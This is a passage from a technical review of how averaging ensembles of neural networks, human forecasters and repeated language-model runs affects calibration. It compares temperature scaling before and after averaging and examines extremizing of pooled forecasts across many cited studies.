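A smaller set of forecasts with 100 members supports this explanation. For the middle third, the slope was 0.11 with ten members and about 0.70 with 100. With ten members, 90% of the forecasts lay between 10% and 60%, but the observed frequencies ranged only from 27% to 34%. With 100 members, the forecasts were less confident, ranging from 19% to 41%, but more informative, because the observed frequencies varied more, from 23% to 36%.

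If votes are separate pieces of evidence, as in the clue example, the vote share is miscalibrated in a different way. It is overconfident with one member and underconfident with three. One vote gives a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 0.8. Three votes give a mean confidence of 0.84 and an accuracy of 0.896, and five give a mean confidence of 0.814 and an accuracy of 0.942.

### Large ensembles of image classifiers

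In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020) trained 1,024 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (128 for each of four designs on each dataset) and 50 more on ImageNet. Deep ensembles were generally better calibrated than single networks before any correction, but they still benefited from temperature scaling. The researchers trained the networks with simple crops and flips, without mixup, so the result agrees with the earlier finding that averaging helps when members are overconfident.

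The team compared methods by their log loss after temperature scaling. They advise against ranking methods by ECE because it is a biased estimate and the bias can differ between models. Their measure is more stable, but temperature scaling removes any general overconfidence or underconfidence before the comparison. The measure therefore shows how useful an ensemble's predictions can become after scaling, not how well calibrated they are before it.

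In one ImageNet experiment, each ensemble member received a different random crop of the image, which required no extra computation. Accuracy improved, but log loss before temperature scaling got worse. After temperature scaling, the ensembles with random crops did better than those without. The crops had moved the ensemble away from a nearly optimal temperature, and less extreme crops avoided the problem. Underconfidence is a likely cause, since members given different parts of an image should disagree more, but log loss alone does not show whether the ensemble was underconfident or overconfident.

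The experiments also show that the number of members can be a misleading guide to how well an ensemble performs. The team measured how many separately trained networks it would take to match each method that needs less training compute, such as MC-dropout or SWAG. Many of these methods averaged dozens of predictions but performed no better than a few separate networks. Their members come from one training run and tend to make similar errors, so adding more improves the predictions only slightly.

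Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, studied how the log loss falls with size. For one image, let μ be the mean probability that networks give to the correct class and σ² the variance of that probability. They proved that the expected log loss of M networks is approximately

$$-\log\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu^2 M}$$

The first term is the loss of an ensemble with infinitely many members, and the second is the extra loss from having only M. With μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.2, the second term is about 0.006 at five members and 0.003 at ten. It halves each time M doubles, so doubling an already large ensemble reduces the loss only slightly.

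They trained at least 64 VGG networks (an older convolutional design) and at least 12 WideResNets of each width on the CIFAR datasets. The measured log loss closely followed a curve of this kind but fell slightly more slowly than 1/M. The pattern was regular enough for the team to predict the corrected log loss of larger ensembles from those with one to four members.

They also fitted a temperature at each ensemble size and found that the temperature converged as members were added. Depending on the dataset and the design, the limit was either above 1, so the ensemble would remain overconfident however many members it had, or below 1, so it would remain underconfident. Wider networks needed higher temperatures, even in large ensembles, because they were more confident.

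Adding members is therefore a limited way to correct overconfidence. Averaging lowers confidence only as much as the members' disagreement allows, and that amount need not be related to how overconfident they are. An ensemble could be perfectly calibrated at some size, but only by coincidence.

*Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (Schut, Key and colleagues, 2021) reports a different kind of curve, for small networks trained on handwritten digits and tested on a mixture of digits and pictures of clothing. To lower the classifier's confidence, the team increased the share of clothing, which it could never classify correctly. At the same confidence, probability-averaged ensembles of five to 50 networks were more accurate than a single network. A higher curve, which the team counts as better, is better only below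 the diagonal. Above it, a higher curve means a more underconfident ensemble.

### Sixteen networks that predict forces on a missile

In *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensemble in Multi-output Regression Task*, Yang and Yee (2023) measured the effect of ensemble size when networks predict quantities instead of classes. Their networks estimated six aerodynamic coefficients of a missile, such as the side force, from its speed, angles and fin positions. They trained the networks on 80% of 9,800 examples generated by an engineering program.

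Each network predicts a mean and a variance for every coefficient. The ensemble predicts the average of the members' means. Its variance is the average of their variances plus the variance of their means, so disagreement among members widens the predicted range. The model is underconfident if, for example, its 60% ranges contain 80% of the true values.

The team trained ensembles of 2, 4, 8 and 16 networks and plotted their reliability. The larger the ensemble, the more underconfident it was. For each coefficient, they then fitted a factor that multiplies the predicted standard deviation and plays the same role as a temperature. A factor below 1 means the original standard deviation was too large.

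| Networks | Mean factor, six coefficients | Factor, side force | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.771 | 0.578 | 2.4 hours |
| 4 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 5 hours |
| 8 | 0.186 | 0.140 | 9.7 hours |
| 16 | 0.135 | 0.108 | 19.4 hours |

With 16 networks, the predicted standard deviations were on average more than seven times too large. The typical prediction error was similar in all four ensembles, so training more networks barely improved accuracy. After the correction, the ensembles were also similarly well calibrated, and the team preferred the one with two networks because it needed the least training.

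Yang and Yee explain the trend with a version of Rahaman and Thiery's score, defined as the squared error minus the predicted variance. Averaging the members' predictions lowers this score by twice the variance of their predicted means.

The identity explains the direction of the trend but only part of its size. The expected variance among the members' means is (1 − 1/M) times its limit, so it less than doubles between 2 and 16 networks. That would widen the predicted standard deviation by at most about 37%, but the fitted factor fell to about a sixth. Chance may account for some of the rest, because two networks sometimes agree closely on a wrong value, and a few such cases can raise the fitted factor. Such agreement is less likely among 16 networks.

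### One larger network instead of several

Training a larger network can also improve predictions. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared an ensemble of four 18-layer ResNets with one wider network. Both had Brier scores of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way.

The two methods also improved the predictions for largely the same images. For each image, the team measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet. The two gains correlated at 0.81 on the ordinary test images and 0.76 on the newer ones. A second comparison, with an ensemble of VGG networks, gave similar results.

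Researchers had often claimed that ensembles have another advantage, which is that their members disagree more on unfamiliar images, so users can treat disagreement as a warning. Abe and colleagues tested this by splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities. For an ensemble, this equals the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance of their probabilities.

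Ensemble members disagreed more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones because single networks were less certain on more of the unfamiliar images. Among images on which single members were equally uncertain, members disagreed nearly as much on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones. The additional disagreement therefore did not provide a separate signal that only an ensemble could detect.

The team then compared ensembles with many single models, including 137 for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, to test whether ensembles are more robust to distribution shift. A single model's accuracy on ordinary images largely predicts its accuracy on shifted ones, and ensembles followed the same trend. For calibration, the team used a squared version of the expected calibration error (ECE), because a single model's ECE on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its ECE on shifted ones. Ensembles were no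 better calibrated under shift than single models with similar calibration on ordinary images.

This is consistent with the large advantage that Ovadia and colleagues found for ensembles on corrupted images, because they mainly compared an ensemble with its own members, while Abe and colleagues compared it with single models that matched its performance on ordinary data. But a larger network is not always a substitute for an ensemble, since the wider network that Ovadia and colleagues tried was no better calibrated under heavy corruption.

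A larger ensemble and a wider single network can have the same Brier score but different confidence. Adding members lowers an ensemble's confidence, whereas Guo and colleagues found that wider networks tended to be more overconfident. Two models with the same score can need opposite corrections if one is underconfident and the other is overconfident.

Lobacheva and colleagues had found a result more favorable to ensembles when they fixed the total number of parameters (adjustable weights). Over a wide range of totals, several medium-sized networks had a lower log loss after temperature scaling than one large network. At four times the standard size, the four smaller networks took 132 seconds to run one after another on the test images, compared with 111 for the large one. The two studies made different comparisons, and a larger network may match an ensemble even if the same number of parameters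 would be better split among several networks. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward and describe ensembling as a reliable way to improve performance.

In a 2023 study, Abe and colleagues tested whether making the members disagree more would improve an ensemble. Across nearly 600 ensembles, training methods that encouraged disagreement helped small networks but harmed large ones. They attribute the harm to images that large networks already classify correctly with high confidence. Members can disagree on such images only if some give the correct class less probability, which makes their predictions worse. In a comparison of more than 1,000 ensembles, using stronger members improved performance much more than mixing different designs did, even though stronger members disagreed less.

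## Correcting an ensemble with temperature before or after averaging

Temperature scaling can correct an ensemble's confidence either by rescaling the members' predictions before averaging them or by rescaling the average. The order matters because averaging lowers confidence where members disagree, so a temperature that suits the members may not suit the ensemble. In most experiments on test data that resemble the training data, choosing the temperature by the ensemble's own predictions worked better, but a large study found that calibrating each member separately worked better under distribution shift.

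### Three procedures

Let z⁽ᵐ⁾ be the logits of member m in an ensemble of M networks. With separate temperatures, one fits a temperature T_m to each member alone and then averages the corrected probabilities:

$$\bar{p}^{\,\text{separate}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z^{(m)}}{T_m}\right)$$

With a shared temperature, one divides every member's logits by the same T before averaging:

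$$\bar{p}^{\,\text{shared}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z^{(m)}}{T}\right)$$

One chooses this T to give the lowest log loss for the average, even if it makes the members' own predictions worse.

To correct after averaging, one leaves the members as they are and rescales their averaged probabilities p̄:

$$p_k^{\,\text{after}} = \frac{\bar{p}_k^{\,1/T}}{\sum_j \bar{p}_j^{\,1/T}}$$

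The earlier example of two independent clues shows how the procedures differ. When the two members agree, their average probability is 0.8, but they are right 94% of the time. When they disagree, the average of 0.5 is already correct. The table gives the best temperatures and their effect.

| Procedure | Temperature | Member's confidence | Ensemble's confidence when members agree | Ensemble's ECE |
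|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | none | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.096 |
| Separate temperatures | 1 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.096 |
| Shared temperature | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |
| After averaging | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0 |

Fitting a separate temperature to each member changes nothing, because each member is already calibrated. Applying one shared temperature to the members before averaging calibrates the ensemble by making each member overconfident by 0.14. Correcting the average instead gives the same ensemble predictions and leaves the members unchanged. Real ensembles have many levels of confidence, so a single temperature rarely removes all of the calibration error.

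### Why the predicted class can change

Applying the temperature after averaging preserves the ensemble's predicted class. It raises all the averaged probabilities to the same positive power and divides them by the same total, so the largest stays the largest. Applying it before averaging preserves each member's predicted class but changes how strongly each member influences the average.

Suppose three members give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, with "dog" the only other class. The temperatures below are chosen for illustration.

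| Procedure | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Ensemble's probability of "cat" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.53 | cat |
| Separate temperatures of 2, 1 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.48 | dog |
| Shared temperature of 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.48 | dog |
| After averaging, temperature of 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.57 | cat |

With separate temperatures, the first member loses some of its influence because only its temperature is above 1. With the shared temperature, its probability can rise only slightly above 0.9, while the other two members' probabilities move well away from 0.5. As a shared temperature approaches zero, each member assigns its most probable class a probability near 1, and the average becomes a majority vote, which "dog" wins here by two to one.

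Such reversals happen only when the leading classes have similar averaged probabilities, so they usually have little effect on accuracy. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Wu and Gales, correcting the members before averaging lowered the accuracy of the LeNet ensemble from 49.20% to 49.17%.

### Pool-Then-Calibrate

Rahaman and Thiery compared the three procedures with plain averaging in 2020. They used the name Pool-Then-Calibrate for correction after averaging. For CIFAR-10, they trained their 30 networks on 950 of the 1,000 labeled images and used the other 50 to fit the temperature.

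With separate temperatures, the individual networks were close to calibrated, but their average was underconfident. The best shared temperature made the networks slightly overconfident and their average nearly calibrated, as in the example of the two clues. Correction after averaging did about as well, and the team preferred it because it was slightly simpler to carry out. They reported that it could halve ECE on a range of tasks with little training data, compared with a standard deep ensemble. In some tests it did better than that:

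| Training and test images | ECE, plain average | ECE, corrected after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 images, mixup | 13.9% | 3.3% |
| The same setting, tested on noisy images | 15.1% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-100, full training set, no mixup | 5.9% | 3.4% |

In the CIFAR-100 test, the log loss was 0.770 with temperature correction after averaging, 0.782 for the plain average and 0.859 with a separate temperature for each member before averaging. Calibrating the members first therefore worsened the log loss as well as the ECE.

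Correction after averaging also improved the calibration of ensembles with fewer than 30 networks. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the ECE from 12.4% to 3.4% for an ensemble of four and from 13.9% to 3.2% for an ensemble of 15. The best temperature was below 1 in all of the team's experiments, so the correction always raised confidence.

With only 1,000 images available, holding out 50 to fit the temperature reduced the CIFAR-10 ensemble's accuracy from 70.7% to 69.9%. ECE also depended on which 50 images the team held out, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. Fitting the temperature on the training images instead did not improve calibration. Corrections with many fitted parameters overfitted the small held-out sets. Replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean brought no consistent gain.

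### LeNet and larger networks on CIFAR-100

Wu and Gales used more data for the correction, choosing temperatures that minimized ECE on 5,000 held-out CIFAR-100 images. They also tried a more flexible correction after averaging, which sorts images into six ranges by the ensemble's confidence and fits a separate temperature to each range.

| Design | No correction | Before averaging | After averaging | After averaging, six temperatures |
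|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 11.55% | 3.24% | 2.19% | 2.33% |
| DenseNet-100 | 2.54% | 2.08% | 1.83% | 1.31% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.58% | 1.62% | 1.56% | 1.71% |
| WideResNet | 3.22% | 1.88% | 1.82% | 1.20% |

Correction mattered most for LeNet, whose ensemble was strongly underconfident. DenseNet-121 barely changed, because its ensemble was already close to calibrated. Correcting after averaging was clearly better only for LeNet. For the other designs, the advantage was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

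In the "before averaging" column, each member had its own temperature, but the team probably chose these temperatures using the ensemble's ECE. Averaging raised LeNet's accuracy by about 7 percentage points, so an ensemble of individually calibrated LeNets should have had an ECE of at least about 7%, not 3.24%. If the team did tune the temperatures for the ensemble, the column shows how well correction before averaging can work with such tuning, but it provides little evidence about calibrating each member alone.

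Choosing the temperature to minimize ECE can worsen the log loss. For DenseNet-100, correction after averaging lowered ECE but raised the log loss from 0.670 to 0.685.

The equal-weight combination of all four designs had an ECE of 15.5% without any correction. Calibrating each design's ensemble before averaging reduced it to 12.2%, while applying a single temperature to the final average reduced it to 2.0%. Doing both gave 2.2%, so calibrating the ensembles first was unnecessary on these test images.

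### Separate and shared temperatures on four tasks

In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) extended the comparison beyond images. Besides CIFAR-10, they used NCI1 (chemical compounds represented as graphs), Covertype (map data for predicting the type of forest) and AG News (news articles in four categories). They compared separate temperatures with a shared one, fitting both by minimizing log loss rather than ECE. The table gives the ensembles' ECE when they held out 5% of the available training data for fitting.

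| Task | Members | No correction | Separate temperatures | Shared temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| NCI1 | 4 | 2.8% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Covertype | 8 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| AG News | 8 | 2.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

On CIFAR-10, separate temperatures lowered the members' average ECE from 1.2% to 0.9% but raised the ensemble's. The shared temperature raised the members' ECE to 1.7% but produced the best-calibrated ensemble. On AG News, separate temperatures lowered the members' ECE from 3.8% to 1.6% but doubled the ensemble's.

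On three of the tasks, the harm from separate temperatures roughly increases with the accuracy gained by averaging. The AG News ensemble was about 2.1 percentage points more accurate than its average member, so perfectly calibrated members would have left it underconfident by at least that much. The gain was 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and only 0.1 on Covertype, where separate temperatures did no harm.

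Fredsgaard and Schmidt conclude that joint tuning is preferable, though the improvements were often modest. They list AG News among the tasks on which the shared temperature improved calibration, but their figures show almost no change there. The shared temperature did clearly better than separate temperatures on that task, mainly because separate temperatures made the ensemble worse.

### The graph task

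NCI1 is the exception, since both corrections made its ensemble's ECE worse. One likely reason is the small amount of data. Holding out 5% of the 3,288 graphs available for training and fitting leaves about 164 for choosing a temperature. With 1% held out, or about 33 graphs, fitting sometimes failed. The average error rate of single networks rose from 20% to 32% with separate temperatures. A positive temperature cannot change a single network's predicted class, so the fitting procedure probably returned unusable values in some runs.

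Choosing log loss as the target may also have contributed. With 20% of the data held out, the shared temperature improved the ensemble's log loss from 0.449 to 0.443, but its ECE rose from 3.9% to 4.8%. This is the reverse of what happened to Wu and Gales's DenseNet-100. The shared temperature reduced ECE only when the team held out half of the data, in which case it fell from 8.6% to 4.1%. The members then had far less training data and their ECE had risen to 11.2%, so there was more error to correct.

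A larger held-out set gives a steadier temperature but leaves less data for training. Holding out 1% to 5% of the data worked best on most tasks. To reduce the loss of training data, Fredsgaard and Schmidt tried giving each member a different held-out set that overlaps with those of two other members. Every example then helps train some members, but at most two members can be tested together on data that neither has seen.

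With 20% held out, using overlapping sets instead of a common one lowered the CIFAR-10 ensemble's error rate from 4.66% to 4.51% but raised its ECE from 0.6% to 0.9%. On AG News, with 5% held out, overlapping sets raised the ECE from 2.1% to 2.8%. A plausible reason for the higher ECE is that a pair disagrees less than a full ensemble does. By the earlier variance formula, two members produce half of the total expected drop in the deviation-from-calibration score and eight produce seven eighths, so a temperature fitted to pairs would not raise the ensemble's confidence enough.

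### A shared temperature or a correction after averaging

Fredsgaard and Schmidt tested correction after averaging only in an experiment smaller than their main ones. On all four tasks, correcting after averaging gave almost the same log loss and ECE as a shared temperature, and the best temperatures were nearly identical. The test used only one random seed, but its results agree with Rahaman and Thiery's. Fredsgaard and Schmidt used the shared temperature in their main experiments because it also let them see how the correction affects individual members.

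Whether one chooses the temperature by the members' predictions or by the ensemble's therefore matters more than the order of the steps. The same applies to other settings that affect confidence. When Fredsgaard and Schmidt chose the amount of weight decay by the CIFAR-10 ensemble's log loss, the best amount was lower than for a single network, and the ensemble's ECE fell from 0.9% to 0.6%. This takes a lot of compute, because one has to train a whole ensemble for every amount one tries.

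Choosing when to stop training is much less demanding. The networks trained for longer when training stopped based on when the ensemble's log loss, rather than each member's, no longer improved. The members generally became less well calibrated, but the ensemble had a lower error rate and log loss on all four tasks. Temperature scaling then brought no consistent further benefit.

### Familiar and shifted images

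Roschewitz and colleagues made a different recommendation. They formed ensembles from random groups of three of their 420 models and compared calibrating each member before averaging the predictions with calibrating the average. They tested the ensembles on familiar images and on unfamiliar ones, such as those from different scanners, hospitals or places.

On familiar test images, temperature scaling after averaging gave a lower ECE than scaling before it for five of the eight datasets: two sets of ordinary photographs, mammograms, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. On shifted images, scaling before averaging consistently gave the lower ECE, including when the members had trained with label smoothing and entropy regularization. The team recommends calibrating the members first if the ensemble has to work under shift.

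This seems to contradict Fredsgaard and Schmidt, who advise against calibrating members individually. But they tested only on data like the training data, where Roschewitz and colleagues also found correction after averaging better on most datasets. For correction before averaging, Fredsgaard and Schmidt prefer a shared temperature chosen for the ensemble, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues calibrated each member individually. Roschewitz and colleagues did not include a shared temperature in their ensemble comparison, so they did not test the procedure that Fredsgaard and Schmidt recommend.

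The remaining difference probably has the same cause as in single networks, where underconfidence on familiar images offset part of the effect of shift. Separate temperatures leave the ensemble underconfident and so keep this offset, whereas correcting after averaging removes it. This explanation is inferred, since the comparison does not show whether the ensembles were underconfident or overconfident, but another of the team's results is consistent with it. Adding a few unrelated texture images when fitting a single network's temperature improved its calibration under shift, but doing the same for ensembles often worsened calibration on both familiar and shifted images. The texture images probably raise the fitted temperature and so lower confidence, which helps an overconfident network but may lower an ensemble's confidence too far.

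The make-up of the ensembles may also matter. Fredsgaard and Schmidt's members shared one design, while those of Roschewitz and colleagues could differ in design or pretraining. Correcting each member with its own temperature before averaging reduces the influence of an unusually overconfident member, which a correction after averaging cannot do. Wu and Gales found no such benefit when they combined different designs, but they tested only on familiar images.

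Correction after averaging can also work under shift. In Rahaman and Thiery's test on noisy images, it had an ECE of only 1.7%. The uncorrected ensemble was still very underconfident on those images, so raising its confidence helped. Whether the correction helps therefore depends on how underconfident the ensemble is and how strong the shift is. Separate temperatures leave some underconfidence that can offset the effect of shift, but no one has chosen the amount to match the shift expected in use. With labeled examples from the new setting, one could fit the temperature to them.

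### Forecasts of El Niño

McAfee and Barnes had a practical reason to correct their climate ensembles only after averaging. They used the members' average entropy to estimate how unpredictable the Pacific was, and this estimate is reliable only if the members are well calibrated. Applying a shared temperature below 1 before averaging would have made calibrated members overconfident and distorted the estimate, whereas correcting after averaging leaves the estimate unchanged.

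Each ensemble predicted the correct phase more often than its best member for every forecast length from one to 24 months. But for forecasts up to about three months ahead, its log loss and Brier score were worse than the best member's. McAfee and Barnes attribute this to underconfidence caused by averaging.

The underconfidence was strongest for forecasts up to five months ahead. Because a single temperature would have been a compromise between these forecasts and the longer ones, the team fitted one for each forecast length. They chose the temperatures by log loss on five simulated climate histories that the networks had not trained on, and tested them on 25 others. For a fair comparison, they also temperature-scaled the individual networks. After scaling, the ensembles no longer scored worse than their best members on short-range forecasts.

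Both the fitting and this test used simulated climate from 1850 to 1949. In simulations of future warming, the networks disagreed more and predicted less accurately from about 2040 onward. McAfee and Barnes did not report how well the corrected ensembles were calibrated in that period. If the pattern Roschewitz and colleagues found for images also holds for climate, scaling temperatures fitted to the earlier period could leave the ensembles overconfident in a warmer climate.

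## Pooled forecasts from people and language models

Averaging also tends to make pooled forecasts of elections, wars and prices underconfident. The members are people or repeated runs of a language model, and each gives the probability of an event. Researchers correct the average by moving it toward 0 or 1, which they call extremizing. Extremizing has improved forecasts from large groups of people, but results for language models are mixed.

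### Noise and partial information

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) trace the problem to two effects in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. One is random error. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1. One forecaster gets this right, another gives odds three times too low, and a third gives odds three times too high. Their probabilities are 0.90, 0.75 and 0.96, with a mean of 0.87. Both errors are a factor of three in odds, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so the low forecast moves the mean more than the high one. Taking the median or averaging the log odds still gives 0.90.

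The other effect is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence and, knowing this, stays closer to 0.5. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* describes two calibrated doctors, one who sees only a patient's scan and one who sees only a blood test. Each gives a probability of 0.9 that the patient is healthy. Someone who saw both results would be more confident, as with the two independent clues. The mean, the median and the average log odds all stay at 0.9, so changing the type of average does not help. Baron and colleagues note that the median can help to separate the two effects, because only the second one distorts it.

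### Raising the odds to a power

The usual correction takes the averaged probability p and an exponent a:

$$p' = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

An exponent of 1 changes nothing, and a larger one moves every forecast except 0.5 toward the nearer end of the scale.

| Average | a = 1.73 | a = 2 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.985 |
| 0.95 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.9999 |

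For two outcomes, this is temperature scaling after averaging, with T = 1/a. Dividing p′ by 1 − p′ gives the new odds, and taking logs gives

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The formula multiplies the logit by *a*, while temperature scaling divides it by *T*. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) shows that the formula is also a form of Platt scaling, an older correction that multiplies the logit by one number and may add another.

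The best exponent depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. If M calibrated forecasters start from even odds and have independent evidence, the correct pooled log odds are the sum of theirs, or M times the average, so the best exponent is M. If they all have the same evidence, the best exponent is 1.

### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

The best-known evidence comes from a tournament that began in 2011, sponsored by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Five university groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for geopolitical events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the winning group's first two years, which covered 199 outcomes, including whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The group randomly assigned the first year's 2,246 participants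 to different kinds of training and to working alone, seeing other people's forecasts, working in teams or trading in a prediction market.

Ungar, Mellors and colleagues compared ways of combining people's forecasts in *The Good Judgment Project* (2012). They took a weighted average of the probabilities and then extremized it with an exponent between 3 and 4. This reduced the error more than giving extra weight to forecasters with higher test scores or discounting old forecasts did. The median was a close second. Extremizing each person's forecast before averaging worked much less well.

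Ungar and colleagues justified the exponent partly by saying that individual forecasts were too close to 0.5. However, the reliability diagrams that Mellers and colleagues later published show slight overconfidence in individual forecasts. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of a question's life were correct only about 70% of the time. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2017), Moore, Swift and colleagues put the overall overconfidence at about 3%, or 1% for trained people working in teams. The group's best algorithm still extremized the average, so pooling probably created the need for correction. Random error can produce both results, since it makes some individual forecasts too extreme while pulling their mean toward the middle.

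Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. Their method averages the log odds and multiplies the result by a single fitted number, and it outperformed several widely used alternatives. According to the summary *Aggregating forecasts*, the alternatives included the mean and the median, and the best multiplier was between 1.161 and 3.921. If the experts were close to calibrated, a multiplier this small for a group this large suggests that they shared most of their evidence.

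In *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, Turner and colleagues (2014) found that the best of their simpler models corrected each forecast first and then averaged the log odds. It improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging and did better on 86% of the problems. This seems to contradict Ungar and colleagues on the order of the steps, but the two teams averaged different quantities. The order makes no difference when all the log odds are multiplied by the same number, because their mean is multiplied by that number too. It does matter when averaging probabilities, since extremizing them first turns the average into something close to a vote share, as a very low shared temperature does for networks.

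### Choosing the exponent and the starting point

An exponent fitted to past questions may suit only those questions. In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Sevilla (2021) therefore tested a value from theory. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden had studied how to combine estimates when an adversary chooses what each expert knows, provided that each additional expert adds less information than the one before. In this worst case, the best multiplier approaches the square root of 3, about 1.73, as the group grows. Their theorem concerns estimates of quantities, and Sevilla applied it to log odds without a proof that it carries over.

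He used 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The table gives Brier scores with every forecaster weighted equally.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Mean probability | 0.138 |
| Mean probability, exponent of 1.60 | 0.127 |
| Mean log odds | 0.130 |
| Mean log odds, multiplier of 1.50 | 0.126 |
| Mean log odds, multiplier from theory | 0.126 |
| The same, moved away from 36% instead of 50% | 0.120 |

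Sevilla chose the values 1.60 and 1.50 using the same questions, which favors them. The multiplier from theory did as well without fitting. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved all the scores, but extremizing still helped, lowering the score of the mean probability from 0.122 to 0.112.

The last row changes the neutral point. If b is the probability before anyone has specific evidence and z̄ is the average log odds, the corrected log odds are

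$$\log\frac{b}{1-b} + a\left(\bar z - \log\frac{b}{1-b}\right)$$

The two doctors show why b matters. If 80% of such patients are healthy, the odds that a patient is healthy start at 4 to 1, and each test alone raises them to 9 to 1. If the tests provide independent evidence, together they raise the odds to about 20 to 1, a probability of 0.95. But if 95% of such patients are healthy, a forecast of 0.9 means that the test lowered the probability. Two independent tests with that result lower it to 0.81, so moving the average toward 1 would be a mistake.

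Sevilla set b to 36%, the share of the same 899 Metaculus questions that had resolved "yes". A forecaster would have had to estimate that share in advance. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, also recommend moving an average away from the overall mean rather than from a fixed midpoint. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, consider when the average should instead become less extreme. The average would need that correction if the forecasters were overconfident and shared nearly all their evidence, because averaging would hardly lower their confidence.

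### Repeated runs of a language model

A language model can forecast the same question many times. Its answers vary because text generation involves chance and, if the model can search the web, each run may find different articles. Alur and colleagues, at Bridgewater AIA Labs, built a system that runs OpenAI's o3 model ten times per question, searching separately each time. They tested it on 498 questions from ForecastBench, which draws on prediction markets and public datasets.

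The average Brier score was 0.1182 for a single run and 0.1140 for the mean of ten runs. The median and a trimmed mean did about as well as the mean. Extremizing with an exponent of 1.73 lowered the score to 0.1076. The full system had the same score but also included a supervising model that ran further searches to settle disagreements, so the exponent may not account for the whole improvement.

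The exponent with the best score on these questions was 2.27, so the raw forecasts were underconfident. For superforecasters, the top performers from forecasting tournaments, the best exponent was 1.72. Alur and colleagues kept 1.73 for their system to avoid fitting the exponent to the test questions. Fitting the correction on an older set of questions gave a score of 0.1104, better than no correction but worse than the fixed exponent.

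*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory with co-authors at MIT, found no benefit from extremizing. The study used GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 newer ForecastBench questions. Averaging ten runs improved the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1417, but extremizing the original forecasts with the same exponent worsened it from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

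| | Alur and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | o3 | GPT-5.1 |
| One run | 0.1182 | 0.1517 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 | 0.1417 |
| Exponent of 1.73 | 0.1076 | 0.1542 |
| Forecasts it was applied to | pooled | probably single runs |

The last row allows only a limited comparison. An appendix to the 2026 paper describes the corrected forecasts as ensemble means, but their score before correction is that of the single runs. Extremizing a single run also magnifies its random error, which averaging would have reduced. So the result shows that this exponent was too large for GPT-5.1's original forecasts, but not that it would have harmed the mean of ten runs.

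The correction also made forecasts of related events less consistent. Probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility should add up to 1, and Yuan and colleagues found that extremizing increased violations of this rule by 28%. For example, if three outcomes each have a probability of 1/3, extremizing would lower each probability to 0.23, for a total of 0.69. The total falls because the formula pushes probabilities away from 0.5, while the neutral value for three outcomes is 1/3.

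Averaging the log odds is not a reliable substitute for extremizing. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) used five runs per question and found that averaging the log odds did not consistently outperform averaging the probabilities. Alur and colleagues multiplied the average log odds by 1.73 and got a score of 0.1085, slightly worse than the score they got by correcting the mean probability.

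All these comparisons use the Brier score and do not measure calibration separately. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a study of pooling forecasts from weaker language models, also uses ECE.

### Shared evidence and shared mistakes

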